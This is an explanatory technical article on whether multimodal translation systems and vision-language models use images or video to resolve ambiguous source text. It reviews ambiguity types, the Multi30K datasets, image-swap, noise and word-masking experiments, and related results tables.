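# Whether multimodal models use images and video to resolve ambiguous text

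## What it means for an image to settle an ambiguous text

The English sentence "We'll have to get rid of that mole" has two correct French translations. If a dermatologist says it, it means *Il va falloir enlever ce grain de beauté*; if a gardener says it, it means *Il va falloir se débarrasser de cette taupe*. A translator can't tell which is meant from the words alone, but a photograph of the mole would settle it. *Tackling Ambiguity with Images* (Futeral, Schmid and colleagues, 2022) uses the sentence as an example from CoMMuTE, a test set that pairs each ambiguous sentence with two pictures.

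Two kinds of software could use such a photograph. Multimodal machine translation systems translate a text with the help of an accompanying image or video, and researchers have held public competitions in this task since 2016. A vision-language model (VLM) is more general. It takes text and images, and sometimes video, and produces text, such as a translation, an answer or a description. In either kind of system, the picture may help determine what the words mean, or it may not affect the output. One good translation is poor evidence of which happened, since a system that guesses between two meanings will be right about half the time. Whether these systems use the picture also bears on the broader claim that models trained on pictures as well as text connect words to the things those words refer to, a connection researchers call grounding.

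### Kinds of ambiguity

"Mole" is a case of word-sense ambiguity, in which one word has several meanings. Elliott, Barrault and colleagues (2017), in *Findings of the Second Shared Task on Multimodal Machine Translation*, give an example with a verb, "passing", which describes a motorcyclist overtaking a vehicle in one sentence and a train crossing water on a bridge in another. French needs *dépasse* for the motorcyclist and *traverse* for the train, but German uses *fährt* for both. Whether an English word is ambiguous for a translator therefore depends on the target language.

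Gender can be ambiguous in the same way. "Baseball player" fits a man or a woman, but a German translator has to pick *Baseballspieler* or *Baseballspielerin*. *Assessing multilingual multimodal image description* (Frank, Elliott and Specia, 2018) shows a case where a translator without the picture picked the masculine and the picture showed women. The problem also arises when translating into English. *Increasing Visual Awareness in Multimodal Neural Machine Translation* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses AmbigCaps, 81,000 Turkish captions with English translations. Turkish is a gender-neutral language, and the dataset's makers removed other clues to gender, so a translator who has to write "he" or "she" must look at the image.

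Sometimes the structure of a sentence is ambiguous even though every word is clear. In "a child wearing a red coat and cap", the cap may or may not be red. It can also be unclear whom a pronoun refers to. In "Ana told Maria that her bag was open", the bag could belong to either woman, and a picture of the open bag on Maria's shoulder would settle it.

In the last kind, the English words are less specific than the target language requires. This kind is easy to overlook because an English speaker would not call the words ambiguous. *Findings of the Third Shared Task on Multimodal Machine Translation* (Barrault, Bougares and colleagues, 2018) lists *Hut*, *Mütze*, *Kappe* and *Helm* among the German words that translators had used for "hat". For a photograph of a boy at a window, an annotator accepted only *Kappe* and *Mütze*. Collective nouns also belong to this kind. A "team" crossing the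 snow could be skiers (*Mannschaft* in German) or sled dogs (*Gespann*).

### How an image enters the model

A neural translation system first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector (a list of numbers). An encoder adjusts these vectors based on the rest of the sentence. A decoder then writes the translation piece by piece, assigning a probability to every possible next piece at each step.

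To add a picture, engineers run it through a network that someone has already trained to recognise objects, and they take that network's internal numbers as a summary of the scene. Ji and colleagues use a network called ResNet-50, which yields 2,048 numbers per image. They convert these to the size of the text vectors, multiply them by a gate (a set of learned weights between 0 and 1), and add the result to the encoding of the sentence:

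encoding = text + gate × image

If training pushes the gate to zero, the system translates from the text alone. The usual training objective does little to prevent this. It rewards the system for giving a high probability to the reference translation, a human translation treated as the correct answer. When the caption is enough to predict that translation, using the image brings no additional reward.

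Futeral and colleagues instead placed the image vectors in the same sequence as the word vectors, so that the encoder can relate individual words to regions of the picture. Many VLMs use a similar design at a much larger scale. They cut the picture into small patches, turn the patches into vectors and line them up with the vectors of the written prompt. A language model then predicts the answer from the whole sequence. Any such system also has a language prior, meaning the predictions it would make from the wording and its training alone.

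### When the image matters

Let x be the source text, v the image and y a translation. Then p(y|x) is the probability that y is the right translation given only the text, and p(y|x,v) is the probability given both the text and the image. The image matters for an item when these two probabilities differ. If the two French versions of the mole sentence each have a probability of one half given only the text, a photograph of a lawn raises the probability of the version with *taupe* to nearly 1. For a sentence such as "The speed limit is 30", a photograph doesn't change the probabilities.

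To get from single items to a whole dataset, researchers average. Entropy, written H, measures how much uncertainty remains, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The conditional mutual information between translation and image, given the text, is the uncertainty that the image removes on average:

I(Y;V|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,V)

The image provides one bit of information for the mole sentence and none for a sentence whose text already settles the translation. If 2 sentences in 100 are like the mole sentence and the other 98 need no picture, images provide an average of 0.02 bits per sentence, counting only the choice of meaning. Images can therefore be decisive for some sentences even though they add very little information on average.

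The formula can describe either the data, if it uses the true probabilities of correct translations, or a model, if it uses the probabilities that the model computes, and these two uses are easy to confuse. Ji and colleagues need the version for models, but a multimodal system always requires an image as input, so it cannot provide p(y|x). They instead use a damaged image, made by setting randomly chosen entries of the image vector to zero. They then take the log probability of the reference translation with the intact image, subtract its log probability with the damaged image, and average the difference over the dataset. A result near zero could mean that the model doesn't use the images, or that the captions can be translated without them.

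### Four questions

Much of the disagreement about these systems comes from running together questions that need different evidence:

1. Does the item need the image?
2. Does the output change when the image changes?
3. Does the output change towards the meaning that the image shows?
4. Does it change because of the relevant part of the image?

Whether an image is needed depends on the text, the picture and the target language, and a careful reader can establish this without running any model. A system is sensitive to the image if its output changes with it, but sensitivity doesn't make the output correct. A system that translated "mole" as *taupe* (the animal) for every photograph of skin and as *grain de beauté* (the skin mark) for every photograph of a lawn would be fully sensitive and always wrong. Correct use requires the output to change towards the meaning in the picture. Even a system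 that does this may have learned only that green photographs go with *taupe*, in which case it would fail on a photograph of the animal on a white table. To find that out, a researcher has to alter parts of the picture or examine the model's internal workings.

A sentence can contain an ambiguous word without being ambiguous itself, so the presence of such a word doesn't establish that an item needs its image. *When Are Images Needed in Multimodal Machine Translation?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses three labels. "The speed limit is 30" has the label "no ambiguity". "He sat on the bank of the river" has the label "resolved by text", because "of the river" rules out the financial meaning of "bank". "He is holding a bat" has the label "vision needed", because the bat could be sports equipment or an animal. Items with the first two labels are text-sufficient, meaning that the words alone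 settle the right answer, and items with the third are image-dependent.

Wang and colleagues made the labels to train a router, a small model that decides from the text alone whether the translator should load the picture. The labels seem to involve a good deal of judgement. Two language models that independently judged whether the text was sufficient gave the same label for only 79% of the sentences, and the team left most of the remaining cases to a third model. The team also discarded sentences that neither the text nor the picture could settle. A text-only system can still translate a "vision needed" sentence correctly. Most people holding a bat are holding the wooden kind, so a system that always guesses that meaning will usually be right.

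### Multi30K and the shared tasks

Most of the early evidence comes from one dataset, *Multi30K* (Elliott, Frank and colleagues, 2016). It contains 31,014 photographs that already had English descriptions. Professional translators translated one description of each photograph into German without seeing the photograph. The researchers withheld the photographs to keep the task as close as possible to ordinary translation, and to keep these translations distinct from a second set of German descriptions that other people wrote directly from the images.

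The German translators worked without the images, which made some captions hard to translate correctly. One caption describes a girl on her phone "gliding slowly down the street". The girl was on skates, but the German has her floating (*schweben*), probably because the translator could not see them. Where the image would have mattered, the German reference is therefore a guess. Training on such references does little to teach a system to use the image, and a system that uses it correctly can score lower for disagreeing with the guess. The later French and Czech translations avoid this problem because their translators saw the images.

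From 2016 to 2018, the annual Conference on Machine Translation ran three public competitions, called shared tasks, using data from Multi30K. The main measure was Meteor, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a system's wording matches a reference translation. *A Shared Task on Multimodal Machine Translation and Crosslingual Image Description* (Specia, Frank and colleagues, 2016) found visual information only marginally useful for translation. On English to German, a text-only baseline scored 52.5. The top two entries, both from a Le Mans team, scored 53.2 each, one with image features and one without. Systems that fed the image directly into a neural translator mostly did worse than the baseline. Dublin City University's entry scored 48.4 with images and 49.7 without.

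The following year's results were less clear. On 1,000 new German test items, the four best systems, which included both text-only and multimodal ones, scored between 53.5 and 54.0, with no statistically significant difference among them. The Le Mans team's multimodal system scored 54.0 and its text-only counterpart 53.8. Human judges, who could see the pictures, rated the Le Mans system 77.8 out of 100 with images and 65.1 without. But they rated a Charles University system trained on extra data lower with images (60.6) than without (68.1). The organisers collected only around 300 to 350 judgements per German system, where 500 is the recommended number, and Elliott and colleagues called the human results preliminary.

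Elliott, one of the organisers, later questioned the human evaluation. *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Translation* (Elliott, 2018) recalls that Elliott had cited it as indisputable evidence that images help, and says he is no longer sure he agrees.

Seven teams entered 45 systems in the 2018 WMT multimodal translation task, and Barrault and colleagues reported that text-only systems remained competitive. Grönroos, Huet and colleagues (2018) used images and had the best automatic scores in both German and French, but in *The MeMAD Submission to the WMT18 Multimodal Translation Task* they described the effect of their visual features as small.

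### How many items need their image

Three years of inconclusive results could mean that the systems used pictures badly or that the test sets rarely required them. Futeral and colleagues checked the English-to-French test sets. They looked up every noun and verb in WordNet, a database of English word senses, then judged by hand whether several senses fitted the sentence and whether the picture showed which one was meant. Both conditions held for 21 of the 1,000 items in the 2016 test set, 20 of the 1,000 from 2017, and 6 of the 461 in Ambiguous COCO, which the 2017 organisers had built around 56 ambiguous verbs. Ambiguous COCO had the lowest share because the rest of the caption usually made the verb's meaning clear.

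Frank and colleagues had found much higher figures for German. They gave a professional translator the pictures and the existing translations, and asked for corrections only where a word was wrong. The translator changed 13.8% of the 2016 test items (Elliott cites 13%) and 6.1% of the validation items, which developers use for tuning. In a separate exercise, a translator worked with the images in view and noted for each caption whether the picture had been necessary.

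| Source | Target language | What counts | 2016 test set | 2017 test set | Ambiguous COCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Futeral and colleagues | French | Several senses of a noun or verb fit the text, and the image decides | 2.1% | 2% | 1.3% |
| Frank and colleagues | German | A translator with the image corrects a translation made without it | 13.8% | – | – |
| Frank and colleagues | German | The translator considers the image necessary, for any reason | – | 20% | 49% |

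The criteria explain much of the gap. Only 37% of the corrections in the 2016 test set resolved a real ambiguity: 27.5% concerned word choice, 7.3% gender and 2.2% the structure of a phrase such as "red coat and cap". The rest dealt with inaccurate English captions (28%), ordinary translation mistakes (25%) and overly literal translations (10%). If the edited sentences divide in the same proportions, about 5% of the test set had an ambiguity that the picture resolved.

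That is still more than double the French figure, but there are good reasons for the remaining gap. A search for the senses of nouns and verbs misses ambiguities of gender and sentence structure. It can also miss distinctions that German makes and English does not, such as *Mantel* and *Jacke* for "coat", which accounts for one of the corrections. Counting corrections, however, misses every case in which the first translator guessed correctly. If half of such guesses were correct, the true figure would be nearer 10% than 5%. The translator's own impressions, at 20% and 49%, are the weakest of these measures because they include cases where the picture only made the work easier, and Frank and colleagues had no control group translating the same captions without pictures.

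Probably between 2% and 10% of the examples in these test sets depend on the image, and the share varies with the target language and the definition of ambiguity.

### Why a corpus score cannot show the difference

Suppose 21 of the 1,000 sentences in a test set are image-dependent. A text-only system that guesses between two meanings gets about half of the 21 right. An otherwise identical multimodal system that used every image perfectly would correct the other 10 or so.

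The correction is usually a single word. German translations in Multi30K average 11 words, so one more correct word might raise its sentence's score by roughly 10 points out of 100. Ten such gains over 1,000 sentences would raise the average by 0.1 points. Even if each of the ten sentences went from 0 to 100, the average would rise by only one point. In 2017, the four leading systems scored within half a point of each other, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

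Frank and colleagues ran a close version of this calculation on real data. They rescored the 2016 entries against the references that their translator had corrected while looking at the pictures. The corrections affected 138 sentences but only 2.2% of the words. No system's Meteor score moved by more than 0.2 points, and the ranking stayed the same.

The corpus score can therefore stay the same whether a system ignores images or uses them perfectly. Even if 100 of 1,000 sentences depend on the image, which is the top of the plausible range, perfect use would correct about 50 sentences and add perhaps half a point. If a multimodal system beats its text-only counterpart by two points on such a test set, most of the gain must come from something other than resolving ambiguity.

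The organisers of the 2018 task tried to avoid the problem with a measure called Lexical Translation Accuracy, which checks only the translations of ambiguous words. The German test set contained 358 instances of these words. But a word counted as ambiguous if it had several translations with different meanings in the data, even if the rest of the sentence made the right one clear. Futeral and colleagues examined the earlier dataset that introduced the method and found that the text was generally enough for a correct translation.

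## Experiments that swap the image for a wrong one or for noise

Changing the picture while keeping the sentence, then checking whether the translation changes, is a more direct test than comparing average scores. Elliott proposed this test in 2018 for systems trained on the Multi30K captions, after the 2017 shared task proved inconclusive. In that task, for example, Oregon State's entry did better without images, and whether images helped Charles University's entry depended on the language pair.

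### Image awareness

In the earlier notation, with y as the reference translation, v̄ as a random photograph from elsewhere in the dataset and E as any measure of how well the system does, Elliott defines image awareness as the mean difference over all N items:

awareness = (1/N) Σ [E(x, y, v) − E(x, y, v̄)]

A positive value means the system does better with the matching image. A system can score near zero even when the picture affects its translations, if the picture improves half of them and worsens the other half.

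Elliott used two versions of E. In the first, the system translates the sentence once with each picture, and Meteor scores both translations against the reference. In the second, E is p(y|x,v), the probability the system assigns to the reference translation. The two versions can give different results, because a new picture may slightly shift the probability of the reference without changing any word of the output, or change several words while barely affecting that probability.

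The test used the 1,014 validation items of Multi30K. Elliott shuffled the images five times, pairing each sentence with five random images. For each shuffle he ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. He then combined the five p values by Fisher's method and required a combined p value of 0.005 or less.

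### Three systems from 2017

Two of the three systems, decinit and trgmul, came from *LIUM-CVC Submissions for WMT17 Multimodal Translation Task* (Caglayan, Aransa and colleagues, 2017). Both compress the whole image into one vector. Decinit uses the image vector to set the decoder's starting state, and trgmul multiplies each German word's vector by a transformed copy of the image vector. The third system, hierattn, came from *Attention Strategies for Multi-Source Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Libovický and Helcl, 2017) and keeps the image regions separate. Before writing each word, its decoder forms one weighted summary of the source sentence and another of the image regions, then combines the two summaries, giving each a weight.

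| System | Meteor, matching image | Meteor, random image | Combined p, Meteor | Combined p, probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| trgmul | 57.3 | 57.3 | 0.533 | below 0.0001 |
| decinit | 57.0 | 56.8 | 0.0003 | 0.772 |
| hierattn | 55.0 | 53.3 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

Of the three systems, only hierattn passes on both Meteor and probability, and it is also the weakest at translation. Of the other two, one passes only on Meteor and the other only on probability.

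The abstract in the ACL Anthology, the field's online archive, says that only one of the three systems is sensitive to the swap, while the paper itself says two. Elliott doesn't explain the difference, but the table fits either count, since two systems pass on Meteor and only one passes on both measures.

The safer count is one. Fisher's method assumes that the five tests are independent, but they aren't, because every shuffle reuses the same sentences and the same scores for the matching images. The combined p values are therefore smaller than they should be. Working back from Elliott's combined statistics gives a typical p value for a single shuffle of about 0.04 for decinit on Meteor, which would miss the threshold; about 0.005 for trgmul on probability, which is right on the threshold; and roughly one in a million for hierattn on Meteor.

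### Help from the right picture, harm from the wrong one

A lower score with a random image could mean that the matching image helps or that the random one distracts. Adding a text-only system to the comparison separates the two:

E(v) − E(v̄) = [E(v) − E(text only)] + [E(text only) − E(v̄)]

The first bracket is how much the matching image helps, and the second is how much the wrong image harms. Elliott's design has no text-only condition, but Libovický and Helcl had run one for hierattn. It scored 32.1 BLEU with images and 33.0 without. BLEU, another score from 0 to 100, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with the reference. These figures come from a different test set and have a margin of about 0.8, so they don't prove that the images made hierattn worse, but they give no sign that matching images helped.

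The size of the drop also suggests that the swapped-in images distracted Hierattn. It lost 1.7 points, but by the estimate in the previous section, perfect use of the correct images would add only about half a point even if one item in ten depended on its image.

One of Elliott's examples shows how this can happen. The sentence describes a man with Mardi Gras beads around his neck who is holding a pole with a banner. With a random picture, hierattn's German translation described the man as wearing a Hawaiian shirt. With the matching picture, it was a garbled sentence about a man with a bald head. Neither version translated "Mardi Gras". The translation scored 45.9 with the matching picture and 40.9 with the random one, so this item adds five points to the system's image awareness, even though the English had no ambiguity for the picture to resolve.

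The result for trgmul is just as hard to interpret. By the same estimate, using the images perfectly may raise the score by as little as 0.1 Meteor points. The scores for trgmul varied by 0.2 points from one shuffle to the next, so the Meteor test could not have detected a system that used every relevant image correctly.

### A gate that closes during training

Wu, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Good for Misconceived Reasons*, considered such swaps indirect evidence, because a difference in scores can have causes unrelated to what the picture shows. They built translation models with a part that reveals how much of the image gets through. Their main model, Gated Fusion, adds the image to the text through a gate, as in the formula given earlier, and computes the gate from the picture and the sentence together:

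gate = sigmoid(W × image + U × text)

W and U are learned weights, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gate has a separate entry for every number in every word's vector, so the model could in principle use the picture for "mole" and ignore it for the other words. A second model, RMMT, searches a collection for the five images that best fit the text and passes them through the same kind of gate, so the sentence doesn't need to come with a photograph.

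On the 2016 German test set, Gated Fusion scored 41.96 BLEU against 41.02 for the same network without images, a respectable gain by the standards of the field at the time. But the average value of the gate on that test set was 4.5 × 10⁻²¹. Across all six test sets, three in German and three in French, the average was at most about 10⁻¹⁴ for Gated Fusion and 10⁻¹¹ for RMMT, and no single entry was larger than 10⁻¹⁰. At such values the image's contribution is smaller than the rounding error of the computer's arithmetic, so the trained models were translating from the text alone.

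The gate began above 0.5, stood at about 0.48 after one pass through the training data, and then fell towards zero. Wu and colleagues suggest that the pictures help early in training because the network that processes them has already learned to recognise objects, while the text encoder starts from random weights. On their account, the pictures become unnecessary as the text encoder improves.

### Why noise can help as much as pictures

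A model that doesn't use its pictures can still beat one trained without them. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, meaning anything in training that keeps a model from fitting its examples too closely. Multi30K has only 29,000 training captions, most of them short and repetitive, so a network with enough parameters can memorise quirks that don't carry over to new sentences. One remedy is weight decay, which pulls all the learned weights towards zero during training, so that a weight stays large only if it keeps helping the model fit the data. Another is to add random noise to the network's internal numbers, which makes it harder for the network to rely on their exact values.

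Overfitting was clearly a problem on this dataset. A text-only network of a standard size, with 49.1 million parameters, scored 38.33 on the 2016 German test set. One with 2.6 million parameters scored 41.02, higher than the reported scores of two recent multimodal systems (39.8 and 39.7). Shrinking the network gained 2.7 points, nearly three times the gain from adding pictures. A multimodal system may therefore beat an oversized text-only baseline only because the baseline overfits.

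To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues retrained the models with random numbers in place of the image features. Elliott's test instead used systems trained on real pictures and gave them wrong ones only afterwards. Three kinds of model, three test sets and two target languages gave 18 comparisons. The models with noise beat the text-only model in 13 of them, and the models with real image features beat it in 14. Real features beat noise 10 times and lost 8 times, about what chance would give. The largest lead for noise, 0.83 points, came on the German version of Ambiguous COCO.

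Weight decay also helped the text-only model, which matched or beat the multimodal ones on German when the rate was well chosen. The same pattern held on VaTex, a set of English video descriptions with Chinese translations. The text-only model scored 35.82, Gated Fusion scored 36.06 with video features and 36.01 with noise, and the text-only model with weight decay scored 36.32. Wu and colleagues also tried RMMT on IWSLT'14, a translation dataset without images, by retrieving images from Multi30K for its sentences. BLEU rose from 28.62 to 29.03, but weight decay alone raised it to 29.14.

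These results suggest that regularisation could explain gains that are too large to come from resolving ambiguity. In French, for example, Caglayan, Aransa and colleagues found that decinit and trgmul beat their text-only baseline by about two BLEU points on the 2016 test set, where only about 2% of the items need the picture. Nobody has reported a French run of those two systems with noise in place of the images, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed there.

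### Blank pictures and pictures from a search engine

Every sentence in the Multi30K dataset describes a photograph, which is unusual. In *Exploring the Necessity of Visual Modality in Multimodal Machine Translation*, Long, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested whether images help with more ordinary text. They took English–German sentences from five sources, turned the important words of each sentence into search queries, and collected five images per sentence from Bing. They then trained the same multimodal system separately with these images, random images and blank images. They also checked 1,000 sentences from each source by hand and counted those for which at least half of the images were irrelevant.

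| Dataset | Sentences with mostly irrelevant images, per 1,000 | Text only (BLEU) | Blank images | Retrieved images | Retrieved minus blank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi30K | 61 | 33.70 | 37.79 | 38.43 | 0.64 |
| Global Voices (news) | 228 | 9.22 | 9.46 | 9.81 | 0.35 |
| MultiUN (United Nations documents) | 663 | 39.49 | 39.52 | 39.53 | 0.01 |
| WMT'16 (news, 100,000 sentences) | 685 | 7.99 | 8.31 | 8.41 | 0.10 |
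| Bible | 761 | 35.23 | 35.39 | 35.42 | 0.03 |

Long and colleagues conclude that images mostly help, and help more when they fit the text. The last column supports the second claim. So does another experiment, in which they collected ten images per sentence and kept the five that a separate network, CLIP, rated closest to the text. This filtering raised BLEU by 0.70 for the Bible but by only 0.07 for Multi30K, where nearly all the images were already relevant.

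On Multi30K, the multimodal system scored 4.7 points higher than the text-only one, but with blank images it still scored 4.1 points higher. Much of this gain may come from the system's different design rather than from regularisation or pictures, because the text-only baseline was an older and simpler network. Real images account for at most the remaining 0.6 points, and even those need not come from anything specifically visual. When Long and colleagues replaced the images with example sentences containing the same search words, the score rose to 39.13, higher than with any of the images.

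The original Multi30K photographs, which are exactly what the captions describe, gave 38.14, slightly less than the images from Bing. This result fits poorly with an explanation based on how well image and text match.

### The same models with words missing

The evidence so far shows that these systems gained little or nothing from pictures when they had the whole caption, but it doesn't show that they were unable to use pictures. In *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues (2019) had already found that such systems use the image when words are missing from the source text. Wu and colleagues checked whether this held for their own models.

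They masked every word that occurs more than 30 times in Multi30K, apart from function words such as "the" and "of". This removed about 45% of the text. They then compared the models on the 2016 German test set:

| Model | Image input | BLEU | Average gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text-only | none | 11.39 | – |
| Text-only with weight decay | none | 11.66 | – |
| Gated Fusion | real features | 14.79 | 0.047 |
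| Gated Fusion | noise | 11.40 | 0.032 |
| RMMT | real features | 16.67 | 0.011 |
| RMMT | noise | 12.08 | 0.010 |

When the text is this badly damaged, regularisation helps very little. Weight decay adds 0.27 points, and noise adds nothing to Gated Fusion and 0.69 points to RMMT. Real images add 3.4 points to Gated Fusion and 5.3 to RMMT. With complete captions, neither real features nor noise was consistently better. Here real features beat noise by 3.4 points in Gated Fusion and 4.6 in RMMT, and the content of the images must account for most of that difference.

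A closed gate shows that the image has no influence, but an open one may be letting through information that doesn't help. With masked text, the gate of Gated Fusion stayed partly open for noise as well, at 0.032, although the noise did not improve the translations. Finding out whether the input is useful therefore requires comparing outputs.

The pictures also made up for only a small part of what the masking had removed, since the text-only model had scored 41.02 on complete captions. In one example, Gated Fusion recovered the little boys and the puppy from the photograph but not the phrase "family picture", which is harder to see. In another, it mistranslated a masked word as *Frauen* ("women"). Wu and colleagues trace the mistake to a woman in the top right corner of the photograph, which was not the part relevant to the masked word.

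### Captions that need the picture

Masked captions are artificial. Li, Ataman and Sennrich (2021), in *Vision Matters When It Should*, instead gave Gated Fusion complete sentences that were ambiguous. They made AmbigCaps, the Turkish–English dataset described earlier, by machine-translating English captions into Turkish, and the model had to translate the Turkish back into English. On average, AmbigCaps has more than one gendered pronoun per English sentence, while Multi30K has about one for every seven sentences.

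Random images changed the BLEU score of Gated Fusion, trained on the English–German Multi30K data, by 0.01 points, as expected from earlier studies. On Multisense, a set of sentences with ambiguous verbs, they changed the same trained model's score by only 0.04 points. The model had not learned to use images for sentences that needed them, so the test set was not the only problem. However, some of the verb senses in Multisense are rare or absent in Multi30K, so the model may not have had the chance to learn them.

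Training on AmbigCaps produced a different result from the same design. Li and colleagues measured how often the translation had a pronoun of the right gender, and they included the text-only condition that Elliott's design lacks:

| Training and test data | Text-only | Gated Fusion, matching image | Gated Fusion, random image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi30K, Turkish to English | 67.0% | 72.2% | 71.7% |
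| AmbigCaps, Turkish to English | 73.9% | 80.9% | 64.4% |

On AmbigCaps, the matching image improves results by 7.0 percentage points and the random image worsens them by 9.5. The harm is a sign that the model uses the picture, because a random photograph will often show a person of the other gender, and a model that follows it will then write the wrong pronoun. The extra Hawaiian shirt in hierattn's output can't be explained this way, because nothing in that sentence depended on what the man was wearing. A drop in an overall quality score can't distinguish these cases. Gender accuracy is a better measure because it covers only the words that should depend on the picture.

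The Multi30K row shows the opposite pattern. The multimodal model beat the text-only one by 5.2 points but lost only half a point of that lead when given random images, so most of the lead did not come from information about who was in the photograph. Comparing the model only with a text-only baseline would have been misleading, though the baseline still helps in interpreting the swap.

Together, AmbigCaps and the masked captions strongly suggest that the early null results came largely from the training data, not from these networks being unable to combine text and images. Li and colleagues also tested a design that places image regions next to the words instead of using a gate, and it behaved in much the same way. Gated Fusion learned to use pictures once the captions required them, even though it lacks the attention to separate image regions, as in hierattn, that Elliott had suspected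 might be crucial.

### Multi30K as training data for newer models

The same concern applies to general vision-language models, which meet far more varied images before anyone trains them to translate. Mąka, Andruszkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Visual Sensitivity of LLMs on Multimodal Machine Translation*, moved the swap from whole sentences to single words. For each piece of the German, French or Czech reference, they computed

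log [p(piece | matching image) / p(piece | random image)]

with the source text and the preceding words held fixed. They made a second comparison with no image at all. In Multi30K most values lie close to zero, with a long tail of pieces for which the image matters a great deal. A sentence-level average buries that tail.

They also measured how ordinary further training on Multi30K affects three open models, Qwen3-VL 4B, Qwen3-VL 8B and IDEFICS 9B. For German, all three improved in BLEU but got worse at choosing the translation that fits the picture on CoMMuTE, where guessing gives 50%. Qwen3-VL 8B rose from 34.8 to 39.0 BLEU, while its CoMMuTE accuracy fell from 75.3% to 69.3%. For French and Czech, the same training improved both scores.

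Mąka and colleagues suspect that German is close enough to English that the models need the images less to learn the task, but they haven't tested this. Another possible reason is that the German translators, unlike the French and Czech ones, worked without the images, so training on their guesses may teach a model to ignore the images.

Sorting test items by whether they need the image also makes the effect of images easier to see. Wang and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-9B with and without images on English-to-Chinese translation. Images raised BLEU from 31.2 to 35.7 on sentences they had labelled "vision needed", and from 42.9 to 43.3 on ambiguous sentences that the text resolves. On sentences without ambiguity, BLEU fell from 46.2 to 45.7 with images.

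## Experiments that take information out of the source text

If translation systems ignore pictures because the caption already determines the translation, they should use the pictures more when words are removed from the caption. In the earlier notation, I(Y;V|X) is small for most captions because the text X leaves little uncertainty about the translation Y for the image V to remove. Deleting words from X increases that uncertainty, so the image can contribute more. If the systems were unable to combine pictures with text, deleting words would make the translations worse without making the pictures more useful.

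Caglayan and colleagues tested this in 2019, when many researchers blamed poor image features or poor ways of feeding them into the model.

### Three ways of cutting a caption

They worked mainly on English-to-French translation with Multi30K, and replaced words with a placeholder in three ways:

| Version | Source text |
| --- | --- |
| Intact | a lady in a blue dress singing |
| Colours masked | a lady in a ___ dress singing |
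| Head nouns masked | a ___ in a blue ___ singing |
| First four words kept | a lady in a ___ ___ ___ |

Masking colours removes about 3% of the words, and masking the head nouns of things visible in the photograph removes 26%. The last version keeps only the first k words of each caption, with k from 0 to 30. At k = 0 only the caption's length is left, so a multimodal system has to describe the picture from scratch. The masking applies to both the training and the test captions.

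They compared a text-only system with three multimodal ones, Init, Direct and Hier. Init compresses the picture into one vector and uses it to set the starting state of the encoder and decoder. Direct and Hier keep a grid of 64 image regions and reweight them before writing each word. Hier has the same design as hierattn in the previous section.

With intact captions, the text-only system scored 70.6 Meteor and the multimodal ones scored between 70.7 and 70.9, not a significant difference. With colours masked, the text-only system scored 68.4 and the others between 68.8 and 69.0. This difference is significant, but it is small because most captions mention no colour. On the 247 that do, the text-only system got 32.5% of the colours right by guessing from the other words, while Init got 36.5% and Direct and Hier got 44.5%. A single vector can probably record which colours a photograph contains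 but not what they belong to, and filling the blanks in "a ___ dog sits under a ___ umbrella" requires both.

Masking nouns had a much larger effect. The text-only system's score fell from 75.9 to 50.5. Direct scored 54.7 with the right pictures and 45.0 when the researchers gave it mismatched ones. Split as in the previous section, this 9.7-point difference consists of a 4.2-point gain from the right picture and a 5.5-point loss from the wrong one, compared with the text-only system. The gains were smaller in German (2.7) and Czech (1.7), perhaps because these systems treated every inflected form as a separate word.

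The gain comes from outputs like the one for "a ___ drinks ___ outside on the ___". The text-only system wrote that a man was drinking wine on the pavement, while the multimodal system correctly wrote that a dog was drinking water on the grass. Even so, the 4.2-point gain is only about a sixth of the drop caused by masking.

Keeping only the first k words shows the change by degrees. Captions average 12 words, and each figure in the last three columns is a difference from Direct with the matching picture:

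| Words kept | Direct, matching picture (Meteor) | Direct, mismatched picture | Text-only | Direct, trained and tested on mismatched pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 32.3 | −6.4 | −3.7 | −3.9 |
| 6 | 42.2 | −5.5 | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| 12 | 64.5 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| 20 | 70.1 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| All | 70.9 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Systems use the picture less when they have more text. A mismatched picture lowers the score by 6.4 points when only four words are left, but by only 0.7 points with the full caption.

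### A control trained on the wrong pictures

The last column of the table comes from a control that Caglayan and colleagues call blinding. They trained Direct from scratch and tested it with mismatched pictures in both stages. The blinded system has the same design and number of weights as the ordinary one, and it receives real image features, but these are unrelated to the captions. If the gains came from the larger network, or from regularisation by an extra input, the blinded system would keep them.

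The system trained with useless visual input lost the gains on masked captions, scoring within 0.3 points of the text-only system at every level of masking. The simplest explanation is that it learned to ignore that input, as also seems to happen with useful pictures when the captions are complete. The gains must therefore come from the content of the pictures. Wu and colleagues reached the same conclusion by replacing image features with noise.

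### Stronger image features

Masking words in a caption can also show which image features are useful, which is hard to tell from the standard test sets. In *On Vision Features in Multimodal Machine Translation*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2022) compared ResNet-50 with a Vision Transformer (ViT), a newer type of network that divides the picture into small patches and keeps a vector for each. They added the features through Gated Fusion or "selective attention", in which each source word draws on the patches most relevant to it before the gate is applied. They masked colours, six common words for people (such as "man" and "girl"), or up to four nouns per caption. The table gives their English-to-German results on the 2016 test set. A colour or person word counts as correct only if its German form is also right.

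| System | Intact captions (BLEU) | Masked colours correct | Masked person words correct | Up to four nouns masked (BLEU) | The same, mismatched picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text-only | 41.02 | 25.9% | 59.5% | 21.64 | – |
| Gated Fusion, ResNet | 41.96 | 27.2% | 60.1% | 21.74 | 20.79 |
| Gated Fusion, ViT | 41.55 | 35.1% | 66.3% | 25.30 | 16.66 |
| Selective attention, ViT | 41.84 | 51.2% | 73.0% | 27.29 | 15.80 |

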